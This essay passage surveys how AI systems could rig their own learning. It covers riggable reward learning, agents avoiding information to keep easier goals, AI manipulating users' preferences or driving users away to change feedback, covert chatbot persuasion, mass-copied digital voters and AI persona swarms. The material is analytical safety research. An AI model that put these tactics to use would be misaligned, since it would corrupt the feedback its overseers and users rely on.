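Developers could break the loop by taking feedback from a panel drawn from a list that the system doesn't control, rather than from whoever happens to be using the product. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how much a system can learn about potential users from existing ones when its predictions affect both. They prove a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. Such a panel avoids part of this trade-off, because driving users away doesn't remove anyone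 from the list.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest starting with everyone an AI system will affect and choosing a smaller group that represents them. Developers could choose the group the way members are chosen for citizens' assemblies, which bring together ordinary people to discuss a public question. Or the people affected could elect representatives or let someone they trust speak for them. Developers have more often recruited raters through online job platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Those raters remain when users leave the product, but they represent whoever does that kind of work.

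A random panel can be much smaller than the population and still usually match its majority. If a large population splits 60 to 40, a random panel of 100 will have a majority for the smaller side only about 2% of the time. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) extends this reasoning to panels that decide many questions together. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many answers, and the number needed also grows with the variety of policies the panel could choose. An AI system can respond to its users in very many ways, so it needs many more answers than a single referendum would.

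Qiu takes the population as given, and a random sample reflects whatever population it is drawn from. After 50 B-supporters leave the 100-user service, a panel drawn from its current users would report that 80% want plan A, while a panel drawn from the original 100 would lean towards plan B. A fixed roll of the original users protects against this shift, and random selection only reduces the work of consulting them.

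Anthropic tried something close to this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. They asked roughly 1,000 American adults, chosen to be broadly representative of the country, to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the results, a method it called Collective Constitutional AI. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec and changed some of the Spec's text.

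Anthropic's panel represented American adults, not Claude's users, so losing customers would not have removed anyone from it. It also left out everyone who used Claude in other countries. A panel of users would have included some of them, but its makeup would have changed with the customer base. These exercises also set only general principles. If a company then trains its model on ratings from current users, those ratings can still pull the model towards the preferences of the people who stayed.

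If a company invites everyone to join a panel and counts whoever replies, it may again miss the people who gave up on its product, since they have little reason to spend an hour explaining how it should work. Paying panel members and replacing those who decline with similar people would help. But "similar" usually means the same age, sex and region, which may not capture what made people leave the product.

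The AI can also change panel members' answers without changing who is on the panel, for example if they use it every day or read news it has selected.

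## Can a learning process be made proof against its own influence?

Changing a panel's answers is one way for an AI to influence its own training. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) examine more generally when an agent can steer what it learns. Their agent learns its goal while already pursuing it, much as an AI does when its developers keep retraining it on its users' feedback. Such an agent may benefit from steering its learning toward a goal that is easier to achieve.

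The main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The child scores 10 points if the answer is "banker", because that goal is easy to achieve, but only 1 if it is "doctor". A child who cares only about the score therefore hopes to hear "banker".

### Riggable and influenceable learning

A history is the record of everything the agent has done and observed. A learning process is a map from complete histories to beliefs about which goal is right. For instance, once the child hears "banker" from either parent, the process gives the banker goal a probability of 1. The definition is broad enough to cover an agent that writes down a goal of its choice and then reads its own note, which few people would call learning.

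A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let e(H) be the average of the possible goals after a complete history H, weighted by the probabilities that the process gives them. (Each goal is a scoring function, so it makes sense to average them.) The process is unriggable if, from every point h that the agent could reach, the expected result

Σ P(H | h, π) · e(H)

is the same for every policy π. The sum runs over all complete histories. If the agent can change the expected result by choosing a different policy, the process is riggable.

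An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. Each possible environment μ comes with its own probabilities for the goals, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in:

P(R | H) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | H)

Here R is a goal, and the sum is over the possible environments. An environment includes how the world would respond to any action, such as what each parent would say if asked.

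Whether the child's process meets these conditions depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Type of process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents would give the same answer, but it could be either one | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either career, whatever the other would say | Unriggable but influenceable | The chance of "banker" is 50% either way, but if the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career |
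| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks a career by picking a parent |

In a comment on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), the researcher Ryan Carey suggests an analogy with treatment effects. An unriggable process is like a treatment that has no effect on average but may still help some patients and harm others, while an uninfluenceable process is like one that has no effect on any patient.

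### How the two conditions are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If the right goal depends only on facts that the agent can't change, investigating may make the agent more certain, but the agent can't expect the evidence to shift its beliefs towards a particular answer.

An unriggable process may still be influenceable, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that it always has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected goal after every history, as long as they may enlarge the set of possible environments. An agent would behave identically under both, because a policy's expected score depends only on the expected goal.

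The proof uses environments that fix a response to every sequence of actions, including those the agent never takes. There are usually far more of these environments than histories, which leaves a lot of freedom to choose each environment's goal so that the averages have the required values. This would be impossible only if the expected goal varied with the policy, which it doesn't in an unriggable process.

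The counterpart can be very artificial. When the parents' answers are independent, the construction assigns these goals:

- If both parents would say "banker", the goal is 1.5 times the banker goal minus 0.5 times the doctor goal.
- If both would say "doctor", the goal is the reverse.
- If they would disagree, the goal is half of each.

Suppose the mother says "banker". Two environments remain possible, and their goals average to the banker goal, as required. But one of them penalises being a doctor, and no parent ever recommended such a goal. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an unriggable process learns anything we want it to learn.

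An unriggable process can still give an agent a reason to interfere. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally scores a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to score a point if its opponent wins instead. Whatever it chooses, there is a 50% chance that its goal will be a win for white, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the switch.

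### Acting against every possible goal

Riggable processes can produce stranger behaviour. Suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1 point under either goal.

| Choice | Score under the banker goal | Score under the doctor goal | Goal the child ends up with | Score the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
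| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both goals, yet the child asks the mother because doing so scores 9 points instead of 1. The child gives up a point, whichever career is right, to control which goal applies.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that this never happens with an unriggable process, and that any riggable process would produce such behaviour if its goals were replaced with certain others.

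An agent may also refuse to learn, as it did in one simulation. The agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but as long as it asked neither, the learning process treated the two careers as equally likely. So it collected the banker's money without asking. It expected 4.9 points but got −0.1 under the doctor goal. Similarly, an AI that would have to follow the result of a poll could gain by never holding it.

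### The 100 users and two cohorts

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss who belongs to a population, but their definitions apply to the 100-user service if we treat carrying out each plan as a possible goal. The rule of following whoever is present is riggable, because the goal is plan B if everyone stays and plan A if the AI drives out 50 B-supporters.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if it aims at what the original 100 people truly wanted on the day the roll closed, because nothing the AI does later can change those facts. If the process instead adds up the ballots that arrive, the AI can rig it by losing some.

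Now suppose the service must admit one of two cohorts of 30 people. Everyone in one cohort wants plan A and everyone in the other wants plan B, but the AI doesn't know which is which. If it admits the A-supporters, plan A wins by 70 to 60. If it admits the B-supporters, plan B wins by 90 to 40. Each plan has a 50% chance whichever cohort the AI picks, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because picking the other cohort would have produced the other plan.

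If the AI has any way to learn how each cohort leans before it chooses one, it could choose the plan by choosing the cohort. This makes the process riggable from the start, even before the AI learns anything, because the condition must hold at every point the AI could reach. An AI that would do better under plan A then has a reason to investigate how the cohorts lean. Hiding applicants' preferences from it won't help if it can infer them from their age, occupation or past purchases.

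Ignorance isn't always enough, for the same reason as in the chess example. Suppose either plan is equally likely to turn out easier to run, and the AI must admit one of two cohorts before anyone knows which plan is easier. Everyone in one cohort will want the easier plan, and everyone in the other will want the harder one. Plan A has a 50% chance of winning whichever cohort the AI admits, but an AI scored on how well it carries out the winning plan will admit the cohort that will want the easier plan.

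A lottery outside the AI's control would solve both problems, since the AI could learn the result but not influence it. Someone would still have to decide who may enter the lottery and prevent the AI from recruiting entrants.

### Counting the people who would have been there

A fixed list of who counts excludes more people every year. The main alternative is to count the population that would have existed if the AI had followed some default policy. People whom the AI drove out would still count, and so would newcomers who would have joined anyway.

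Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by replacing its result with the one it would have reached if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. In their example, an agent's goal is in an envelope. If the agent must follow whatever the envelope contains in an hour, it can write its own goal. It gains nothing by doing this if it must instead follow what the envelope would have contained if the agent had never been switched on, because its own note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

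The difficulty is that the choice of default decides the answer. In the simulation, the default was to go to the mother, so the right goal was whatever she would say. If the default had been to go to the father, his answer would have been right instead. The same thing happens with the 100 users.

| Default policy | Who would be there | Winning plan |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the service as it is and closed to newcomers | 40 who want A, 60 who want B | B |
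| Open sign-up, which attracts 30 A-supporters | 70 who want A, 60 who want B | A |
| Open sign-up and advertise it, which attracts 30 supporters of each plan | 70 who want A, 90 who want B | B |
| Introduce the clumsy sign-in page that was already planned | 40 who want A, 10 who want B | A |
| Close the service | Nobody | None |

A running service already has an admissions policy and a schedule of updates, so "do nothing" doesn't identify one of these rows. The AI would be unable to rig the result, but a designer who knew how each group leaned could still get either plan by choosing the default.

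A default also becomes less useful over time. Nobody can observe the population that would have existed, so the AI's estimate gets harder to check each year. Over several generations, an AI with wide influence would affect who was born. It would then follow the estimated wishes of people who never existed, while ignoring living people who were born because of its actions. The method is more promising for a single update to a service, where developers could keep the old version running for a random group of users and see who stayed.

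Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if humans can modify it while it runs. An AI could influence the people making the changes, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to settle a great deal in advance. If they get the membership rule wrong, the protection against rigging also makes the mistake hard to correct. Coherent extrapolated volition loses some of this protection if its first result can rewrite the procedure.

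### When the same people change their minds

A fixed roll does not protect against an AI that persuades people who are on it, because they keep their votes. In the earlier example, 25 of the 60 B-supporters switched, and plan A won by 65 to 35.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine which of a person's preferences an AI should follow when it can change them. In one example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this, and gives the first attempt a score of −100. Once converted, he gives each further dose of conspiracy theories a score of 100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, converting him produces a higher total than not converting him from the third step onwards.

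Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Four of them show what developers could do about the 25 users.

| Preferences that count | Can persuasion change the plan? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Those each person had at the start | No | People cannot change their minds |
| Those each person has at the time | Yes | The AI gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Those each person has at the end | Yes | Earlier objections count for nothing |
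| Those each person would have had without the AI | No | Anything people learn from the AI counts for nothing |

An AI that follows people's initial preferences can still have reason to influence them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that follows his initial ambition will push him into that life and keep him in it, however miserable he becomes.

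Making the AI pursue only immediate results is another of the eight. This rules out slow forms of influence, but clickbait works at once and the loss of trust it causes comes later. YouTube explored longer time horizons partly for this reason. Judging an AI over short periods, as a kind of term limit, can therefore encourage some forms of influence while preventing others.

The most cautious objective allows an action only if every version of the person would prefer it to the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case, no action meets that condition, so the AI must do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk harmful influence or are too cautious to be practical.

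They suggest that the same mathematics could describe the changing combined preferences of a group. It would then make no difference whether plan A won because 50 B-supporters left or because 25 changed their minds. One safeguard might cover both cases, but it would overlook that the people who left still want plan B, while those who changed their minds do not.

### Removing the incentive to influence people

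Developers could avoid having to decide which preferences are right by making sure the AI gains nothing from changing them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose training an agent as if certain parts of the world would develop in a default way, whatever the agent did. They call these parts "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what we want them to be and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them.

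In the simplest test, an agent can reach an ice cream by a long path for 1 point or a short path for 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent whose training score assumes that the person stays put gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long path. But it takes the short path if the person falls in by accident.

An AI trained this way might not drive out the 50 B-supporters, but it could still switch to plan A if a badly designed sign-in page drove them out. That would happen if the default restarted from the current population. A default that ran from the launch of the service would still count them.

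Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. Treating users' interests as delicate made those interests change more slowly without noticeably reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15% to training time. Interests still changed, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, even when the recommendations are random. Removing the incentive to influence people protects them only if accidental influence is rarely harmful, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge is hard to prove.

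Farquhar and colleagues call the decision about what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical one. They didn't treat users' loyalty as delicate, because they thought it acceptable to win loyalty through good service, so the mix of users changed about as fast as before. A developer could protect the mix of users in the same way as their interests, but this would remove the AI's reason to keep users as well as its reason to drive them away.

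### Can chatbots change voters' minds?

How much this matters depends partly on how persuasive AI is in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 people recruited from registered voters in three American states. Participants spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

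The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a hypothetical ballot question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The effect of the hidden persuasion is too small to distinguish from zero.

In the 100-user service, plan A wins if 11 of the 60 B-supporters switch. If the same percentages applied to those 60, hidden persuasion would convert fewer than one of them, while an open conversation would convert about 13, enough for plan A to win 53 to 47.

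The chatbot had few opportunities for hidden persuasion. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Low exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did encounter the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Weekly surveys showed no clear increase in the effect over time.

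The experiment covered one fairly obscure issue and gave the chatbot restrained instructions. A company might get larger effects by training a model to be more persuasive. It could also have the chatbot raise politics more often or argue more forcefully, but Velez and colleagues point out that this would make the effort easier to detect. Even the restrained version made people slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot, though they sent about as many messages during the experiment as other participants did. If such users eventually left, an attempt to change users' preferences would also change who the users are.

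AI can also affect who turns out to vote. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for candidates in three countries. In the United States, Kamala Harris's supporters rated their likelihood of voting about 2 points higher out of 100 after talking to a chatbot favouring her than after talking to one favouring Donald Trump. Trump's supporters showed a similar effect in the other direction. These were stated intentions, not recorded votes. A chatbot that only encourages one side to vote can change an election without changing anyone's mind about the candidates. Fixing the roll of eligible voters doesn't prevent this if only those who vote are counted.

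### Why not forbid all influence?

A complete ban on influence may be impossible, because people often form their preferences while being asked about them. *Constructive Alignment* cites experiments in which people liked a medical treatment more when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, although the odds were the same. An AI has to word its questions somehow, and the wording can affect the answers.

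A ban would also block changes that people have good reason to want. Schools try to teach fairness and tolerance, and health services try to help people stop wanting cigarettes. Carroll and colleagues observe that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of an AI tutor or therapy chatbot.

Suppose the AI tells the 100 users, truthfully, that plan B would expose their medical records, and 25 of the B-supporters switch to plan A, making the vote 65 to 35. Following their initial preferences would hold them to a choice they made without knowing an important fact. If the AI had lied about the records, the vote would be the same, but there would be a strong case for ignoring the change. The conditions for unriggable and uninfluenceable learning don't distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues similarly find that influence in the same mathematical example can seem harmful or welcome,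 depending on the story behind it.

A rule for legitimate influence must therefore consider how the AI changed someone's mind. Requiring the AI to be open about its aims would rule out the hidden persuasion that Velez and colleagues tested, but would allow the open conversation that was about ten times as effective. Requiring it to tell the truth would help more, if developers could enforce this. Lin and colleagues' chatbots were instructed to be truthful, but commentators Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), warn that such systems can still spread "uneven inaccuracies". Even accurate facts can mislead if the AI chooses which ones people hear, so someone would also need to check what it left out.

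## If minds and identities can be copied, can each still have one vote?

Copying software takes almost no effort, unlike persuading people, recruiting them or driving them away. If digital minds could vote, someone who wanted plan A to win could create as many supporters of it as they could afford to run. Even if digital minds couldn't vote, that person could open accounts for people who don't exist. These threats need different remedies because a new mind, unlike a false identity, may have a real claim to be counted.

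### How quickly copies could win a vote

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that anyone with enough computers can copy software quickly and exactly. If a mind and its copies doubled in number every day, there would be about 16.8 million of them after 24 days, enough to outnumber ten million voters. If they doubled every month, this would take two years. In most countries, a human baby can't vote until it turns 18, and its parents can't be sure how it will vote.

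Hardware limits how fast minds can multiply, since each one needs a computer to run on. But Shulman and Bostrom note that manufacturers can build hardware rapidly as long as its output pays for it, so minds that earned enough could fund more copies of themselves.

Changing the result of a close vote takes far fewer copies. Suppose one of the 40 supporters of plan A in the 100-user service is a digital mind. After five doublings it has become 32 minds, and plan A wins by 71 to 60.

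Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Their reasoning is hard to fault. If every mind has an equal vote and anyone may create minds with chosen opinions, whoever creates the most of them will win elections. Even if nobody planned it, without regulation the kinds of mind that copy themselves most would come to outnumber the rest, and their values would override those of the existing electorate.

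Constitutional limits on what voters may decide would lower the stakes of a vote without changing who wins. Shulman and Bostrom think humans could do well with even a tiny guaranteed share of resources. In their example, digital minds that are very efficient at turning resources into well-being get 99.99%, and humans get 0.01%. From an ordinary human point of view, this might still be at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. Such a guarantee would be hard to keep in force once the people it protects are a small minority.

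### Which AI systems would have a claim to vote?

The dilemma arises only if some digital minds ought to have a vote. Neither the all-affected principle nor the all-subjected principle alone settles whether any should. Both describe how a member must be related to a decision, but not what kind of thing can be a member. A dam affects a river, and a law can regulate a chess program, but nobody would give the river or the program a vote.

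The all-affected principle needs an account of which interests matter. A chess program pursues a goal and a virus is organised to reproduce, so in a thin sense both have interests that a decision can set back. The principle can exclude them by counting only conscious beings, meaning those that have experiences. A stricter test, such as the ability to plan one's own life, would also exclude infants and some people with severe disabilities. It would imply that their interests deserve no political concern, which is much harder to accept than denying them a vote.

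The all-subjected principle needs an account of who can be subject to law. On a purely legal reading, anything the law treats as a legal person qualifies. Legislatures and courts can grant that status freely, and some in India and New Zealand have granted it to rivers. A government could then admit or exclude AI systems by changing the definition of a legal person. A more demanding reading fits Beckman's view that a governing body claims the right to regulate people's conduct. On this reading, a subject must be a legal person and must also be able to follow rules and to judge whether the authority behind them is legitimate, neither of which a river can do.

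It makes sense to require both consciousness and the capacity to take part in order to vote. A machine that could suffer but couldn't understand an election would, like an animal, have a claim to protection but not to a ballot. A machine that experienced nothing would have no welfare for a vote to protect, even if it reasoned brilliantly about law.

If an AI met both conditions, what it was made of would be a poor reason to refuse it a vote. Bostrom and Shulman propose two principles against discrimination, under which beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or chips and whether they were born or built. Equal moral status doesn't guarantee equal political power, but anyone who wants to give such AIs less power needs a reason other than what they are made of or how they came to exist.

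One difficulty is that developers choose an AI's goals, so its vote may just repeat its developer's. Human parents shape their children too, but much less precisely. Another difficulty is knowing whether an AI is conscious to any degree, which Bostrom and Shulman think isn't obvious for present or near-term systems. What chatbots write about their own feelings is weak evidence, because they learned to write from people who have feelings.

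Developers could also exploit the conditions for having a vote. To get obedient workers without votes, a company could build minds that suffer but cannot question authority. It could gain votes by building minds that barely meet the conditions.

### What to do about copies

Shulman and Bostrom ask what humans would do if they could reproduce as easily as digital minds. If pouring garden waste into a biochemical reactor produced a baby every few minutes, societies would surely restrict its use. If people could duplicate themselves, societies would change their constitutions to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". Restrictions that humans would accept for themselves then may also be acceptable for digital minds.

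The table applies five rules to the service after the digital A-supporter has made 31 copies of itself.

| Rule | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy has a vote | Plan A, 71 to 60 | Anyone who can pay for computers can buy the result |
| Nobody may make copies, and officials remove any they find | Plan B, 60 to 40 | Officials must inspect private computers, and removing a copy may amount to killing it |
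| A creator shares one vote with its copies | Plan B, 60 to 40 | Copies that have grown apart still hold 1/32 of a vote each |
| Copies may vote after 18 years | Plan B, 60 to 40, and then plan A, 71 to 60 | The copies have no say for 18 years, and then they win |
| No digital mind may vote | Plan B, 60 to 39 | Digital minds live under rules that others make for them |

Governments could restrict copying without banning it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest requiring creators to post a bond large enough to meet the needs of the minds they create, or issuing permits up to a quota. A bond would protect the new minds' welfare, but wealthy people could still create voters. With a quota, whoever issues the permits would control who can add voters to the electorate.

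Bostrom and Shulman accept that enforcing either rule would require society to know what happens inside any privately owned computer that can house a mind. To protect privacy, they suggest sending in a digital inspector that reports any crimes and then discards its memories of the visit.

Limiting the number of minds isn't enough, because the owner of the computers can replace one mind with another. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favour frequently deleting outdated minds and running the newest version in their place. An owner could delete 30 minds that want plan B and start 30 that want plan A without exceeding a quota of 30. To humans this might look like a routine software update. A limit on creating minds therefore needs a matching limit on deleting them.

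Under vote-sharing, copying a mind no longer adds voting power, since 32 minds sharing one vote have no more power than one mind. But the result depends on whose vote the copies share. Suppose all 60 B-supporters were digital minds, and each copy took half the vote of the mind it came from. Someone could steal one copy of each, alter the copies to want plan A, and win by 70 to 30. Shulman and Bostrom instead have the creator share its vote, so a thief could give the stolen copies only parts of the thief's own vote. But companies would probably make most digital minds, and a company has no vote to share, so its minds would have none unless the law provided one in some other way.

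The rule must also specify what happens to a deleted copy's share of the vote. If it returns to the surviving copies, a majority of the copies could gain voting power by deleting those that disagree.

A waiting period works badly for minds that run at different speeds. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human ones. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would live through 18 years of experience in under a week, so a wait measured in experience would hardly delay its vote. A wait of 18 calendar years would feel to it like 18,000 years, and minds that their owners replaced every few months would never qualify.

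Excluding every digital mind is the simplest rule, and its defenders can appeal to the special ties between members of a community. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing many human groups. These ties may not even separate humans from digital minds, because people could be closer to a digital adviser or colleague than to human strangers on the other side of the world.

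Bostrom and Shulman suggest a narrower exclusion, which would limit the political power of illegally mass-produced minds even if they matter morally as much as anyone else. This is hard on the copies, which didn't choose how they came into existence. But if the law punished only the creator and let the copies vote, the creator's side could still win the election and repeal the law.

Shulman and Bostrom also consider protecting humans by creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold human rights. This would rig the electorate, though for a good cause. They recognise that engineering someone's consent in advance may be objectionable, and compare it to genetically engineering children to have particular dispositions. Creating such a majority would also set a precedent that a later government with worse aims could follow.

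Vote-sharing deals with exact copies better than the other rules, because it removes the reward for copying without banning it or denying the copies a say. But it doesn't cover minds designed from scratch, which could all want plan A without being copies of anyone. Only rules about who may create minds, and with what opinions, would deal with those.

### When does a copy become someone else?

Whether copies should share a vote depends partly on whether they are different people. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running in two places. In a later work, they hold that running a conscious program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. But they also suggest that related copies may share rights and responsibilities, as a person does with their earlier self, because two copies may have more in common than one person has at 20 and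 at 70. On this view, each copy's suffering can count separately even if the copies share one vote.

The answer depends on what voting is for. If people need votes to protect their interests, two copies need separate votes as soon as someone can harm one without harming the other, which is already possible when they start running on different machines. If votes are valuable because they combine many people's judgments, an exact copy's vote adds nothing. The wisdom of crowds depends on independent judgments, and 101 copies that always reach the same conclusion are right no more often than one of them.

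A law could give copies larger shares of a vote as they grew apart, but officials would need to measure the difference. If they compared political opinions, copies would gain power by disagreeing with each other, and no human has to pass a test like that. If they compared memories, a creator could give each copy a different set of trivial ones. If they used the time since copying, they would have to account for minds that run at different speeds.

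### Voting rules that false names can't beat

A false identity raises no question about personhood, because the only person behind it is the one who made it. Computer scientists call fake and duplicate identities Sybils. They call a voting rule false-name-proof if no voter can gain by casting extra votes under other names. Majority rule isn't false-name-proof, since one extra vote can break a tie.

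Some voting rules are false-name-proof, meaning that nobody gains by voting more than once, but they ignore most of what voters want. Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2007) identifies every rule that treats all options alike and never rewards casting extra votes or abstaining. With some fixed probability, such a rule picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that option wins. If not, a coin toss decides between them.

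With only two options, the proof is short. Suppose each has at least one vote:

1. Another vote for plan A can't raise A's chance of winning, or an A-supporter would gain by casting it under a false name.
2. It can't lower A's chance either, or an A-supporter would do better to stay at home.
3. The same holds for another vote for plan B, so A's chance is the same at 40 to 60 as at 1 to 1.
4. At 1 to 1, a rule that treats the plans alike must give each a chance of one half.

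The service would therefore toss a coin to decide its 60 to 40 vote, and would do the same if the vote were 100 to 1. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) extends the impossibility results to a weaker form of the requirement. The service could avoid the coin by favouring one option, for example by keeping plan B unless everyone voted for plan A. False names couldn't bring in plan A under that rule, but a single user could block it.

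Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, escape this result by assuming that extra votes cost something, such as the effort of opening another email account. Let winning be worth 1 to each voter, and let every extra vote cost c. If both options have votes and A is ahead, their best rule gives A a chance of

min{1, ½ + c(a − b)}

where a and b are the numbers of votes for A and B. An extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most c and costs c, so nobody gains by casting one. In large elections, the rule almost always picks the option that would have won an honest majority vote.

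How well this rule works for a small group depends on the cost of a new account. If winning is worth $1,000 to a voter and a new account costs $1, then c is 0.001. An option must lead by 500 votes to be certain of winning, and in the 100-user service plan B would win only 52% of the time. Wagman and Conitzer mention puzzles that distinguish humans from machines as one source of cost. AI that can solve the puzzles lowers that cost and weakens the rule.

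Groups of voters who coordinate are a worse problem. If c is 0.15 and two people support each option, the two A-supporters can agree to cast one extra vote each. This raises A's chance from 50% to 80%, so each of them gains 0.3 at a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer also find the best rule that resists such groups, but its outcome depends much less on the votes. At a cost of 0.1 per extra vote, their ordinary rule would always choose plan B in the 100-user service, while the group-resistant rule would choose it only about 54% of the time.

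### Leaving a margin for fake voters

In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) accept that some fake voters will get in, and try to stop them from changing the status quo against the wishes of the genuine voters.

Suppose a share s of voters is fake. In the worst case, every fake votes for a proposed change. To be sure that most genuine voters also want it, the change needs more votes than all the fakes and half the genuine voters together:

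s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

If 20 of 100 accounts are fake, a change needs at least 61 votes to guarantee support from a majority of the 80 genuine voters. Even if all 20 fake accounts vote for it, the other 41 votes come from genuine voters.

If the fake voters instead oppose a change that most genuine voters want, the change has to reach the higher threshold with genuine votes alone.

| Share of voters who are fake | Support a change needs among all votes | Genuine support it needs if every fake opposes it |
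|---|---|---|
| 0% | More than 50% | More than 50% |
| 10% | More than 55% | More than 61% |
| 20% | More than 60% | More than 75% |
| 30% | More than 65% | More than 93% |
| One third | More than two thirds | Even 100% is not enough |

Once a third of voters are fake, they can block a change that every genuine voter wants. With fewer fake voters, the genuine voters can still make a change if enough of them agree.

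In the 100-user service, suppose an AI adds 25 fake A-supporters, so a fifth of the 125 accounts are fake. If plan B is already running, A gets 65 votes, or 52%. That would win under majority rule but falls short of the required 60%, so B stays in place, as most genuine users want. If plan A is already running, B gets only 48%, so A stays in place even though 60 of the 100 genuine users oppose it. An AI could therefore keep its preferred plan in place much more easily if it could introduce that plan before anyone voted.

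The rule also depends on a good estimate of s. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of accounts and adding a margin for error. If officials think 10% of voters are fake when the real figure is 20%, they will set the threshold at 55%. Among 100 voters, a change could then pass with 20 fake votes and 36 genuine ones, even though 44 of the 80 genuine voters opposed it. People who prefer the status quo can also benefit from exaggerating the number of fakes, because that raises the threshold.

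Fake voters have more power when some genuine voters don't vote. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which three genuine voters want to keep the status quo and two fake voters want to change it. If two of the genuine voters don't vote, the fake voters win by 2 to 1. Adding two imaginary votes for the status quo would defeat the change by 3 to 2.

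Low turnout is common in online votes. Meir and colleagues cite a vote on how to spend public money in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people voted. With about 4,800 genuine votes, 2,400 fake ones would have made up a third of the total, enough to block any change under the rule that Shahaf and colleagues propose. If everyone had voted, blocking change would have taken 32,000 fake votes. Meir and colleagues find that it helps a great deal if people who don't vote pass their votes to an active voter with similar views. Low turnout is another reason for an AI service to keep asking a representative panel, because fake users have more influence when real users rarely give feedback.

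### Swarms of AI accounts

AI could make false identities cheaper and harder to detect. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared aims while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses. The agents need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

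The cases they document are more limited. Deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of people) appeared in election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States in 2024. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network has published the same articles on hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues infer that its main purpose is to reach the programs that collect text for training language models. If so, its operators are using an invented public to influence what AI systems learn.

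A 2016 Twitter campaign gives some reason to doubt that fake accounts easily change votes. Human operators ran it for Russia's Internet Research Agency. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues note that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that AI could remove some of the limits on cost and speed that its human staff faced.

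The rest of their argument is a projection, which they present as conditional. One operator might run thousands of AI personas that join online communities, make a fringe opinion look popular, harass critics into silence, or discourage particular groups from voting. How much of this happens will depend on how platforms rank posts and make money, and on how people react. None of the cases they cite shows a full swarm changing an election result.

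A voter register partly protects an election from personas, which can argue online but can't collect a ballot. But when an AI service learns from whoever opens an account, every persona that rates an answer joins the feedback population, and a persona can rate thousands of answers in the time a person takes to rate one.

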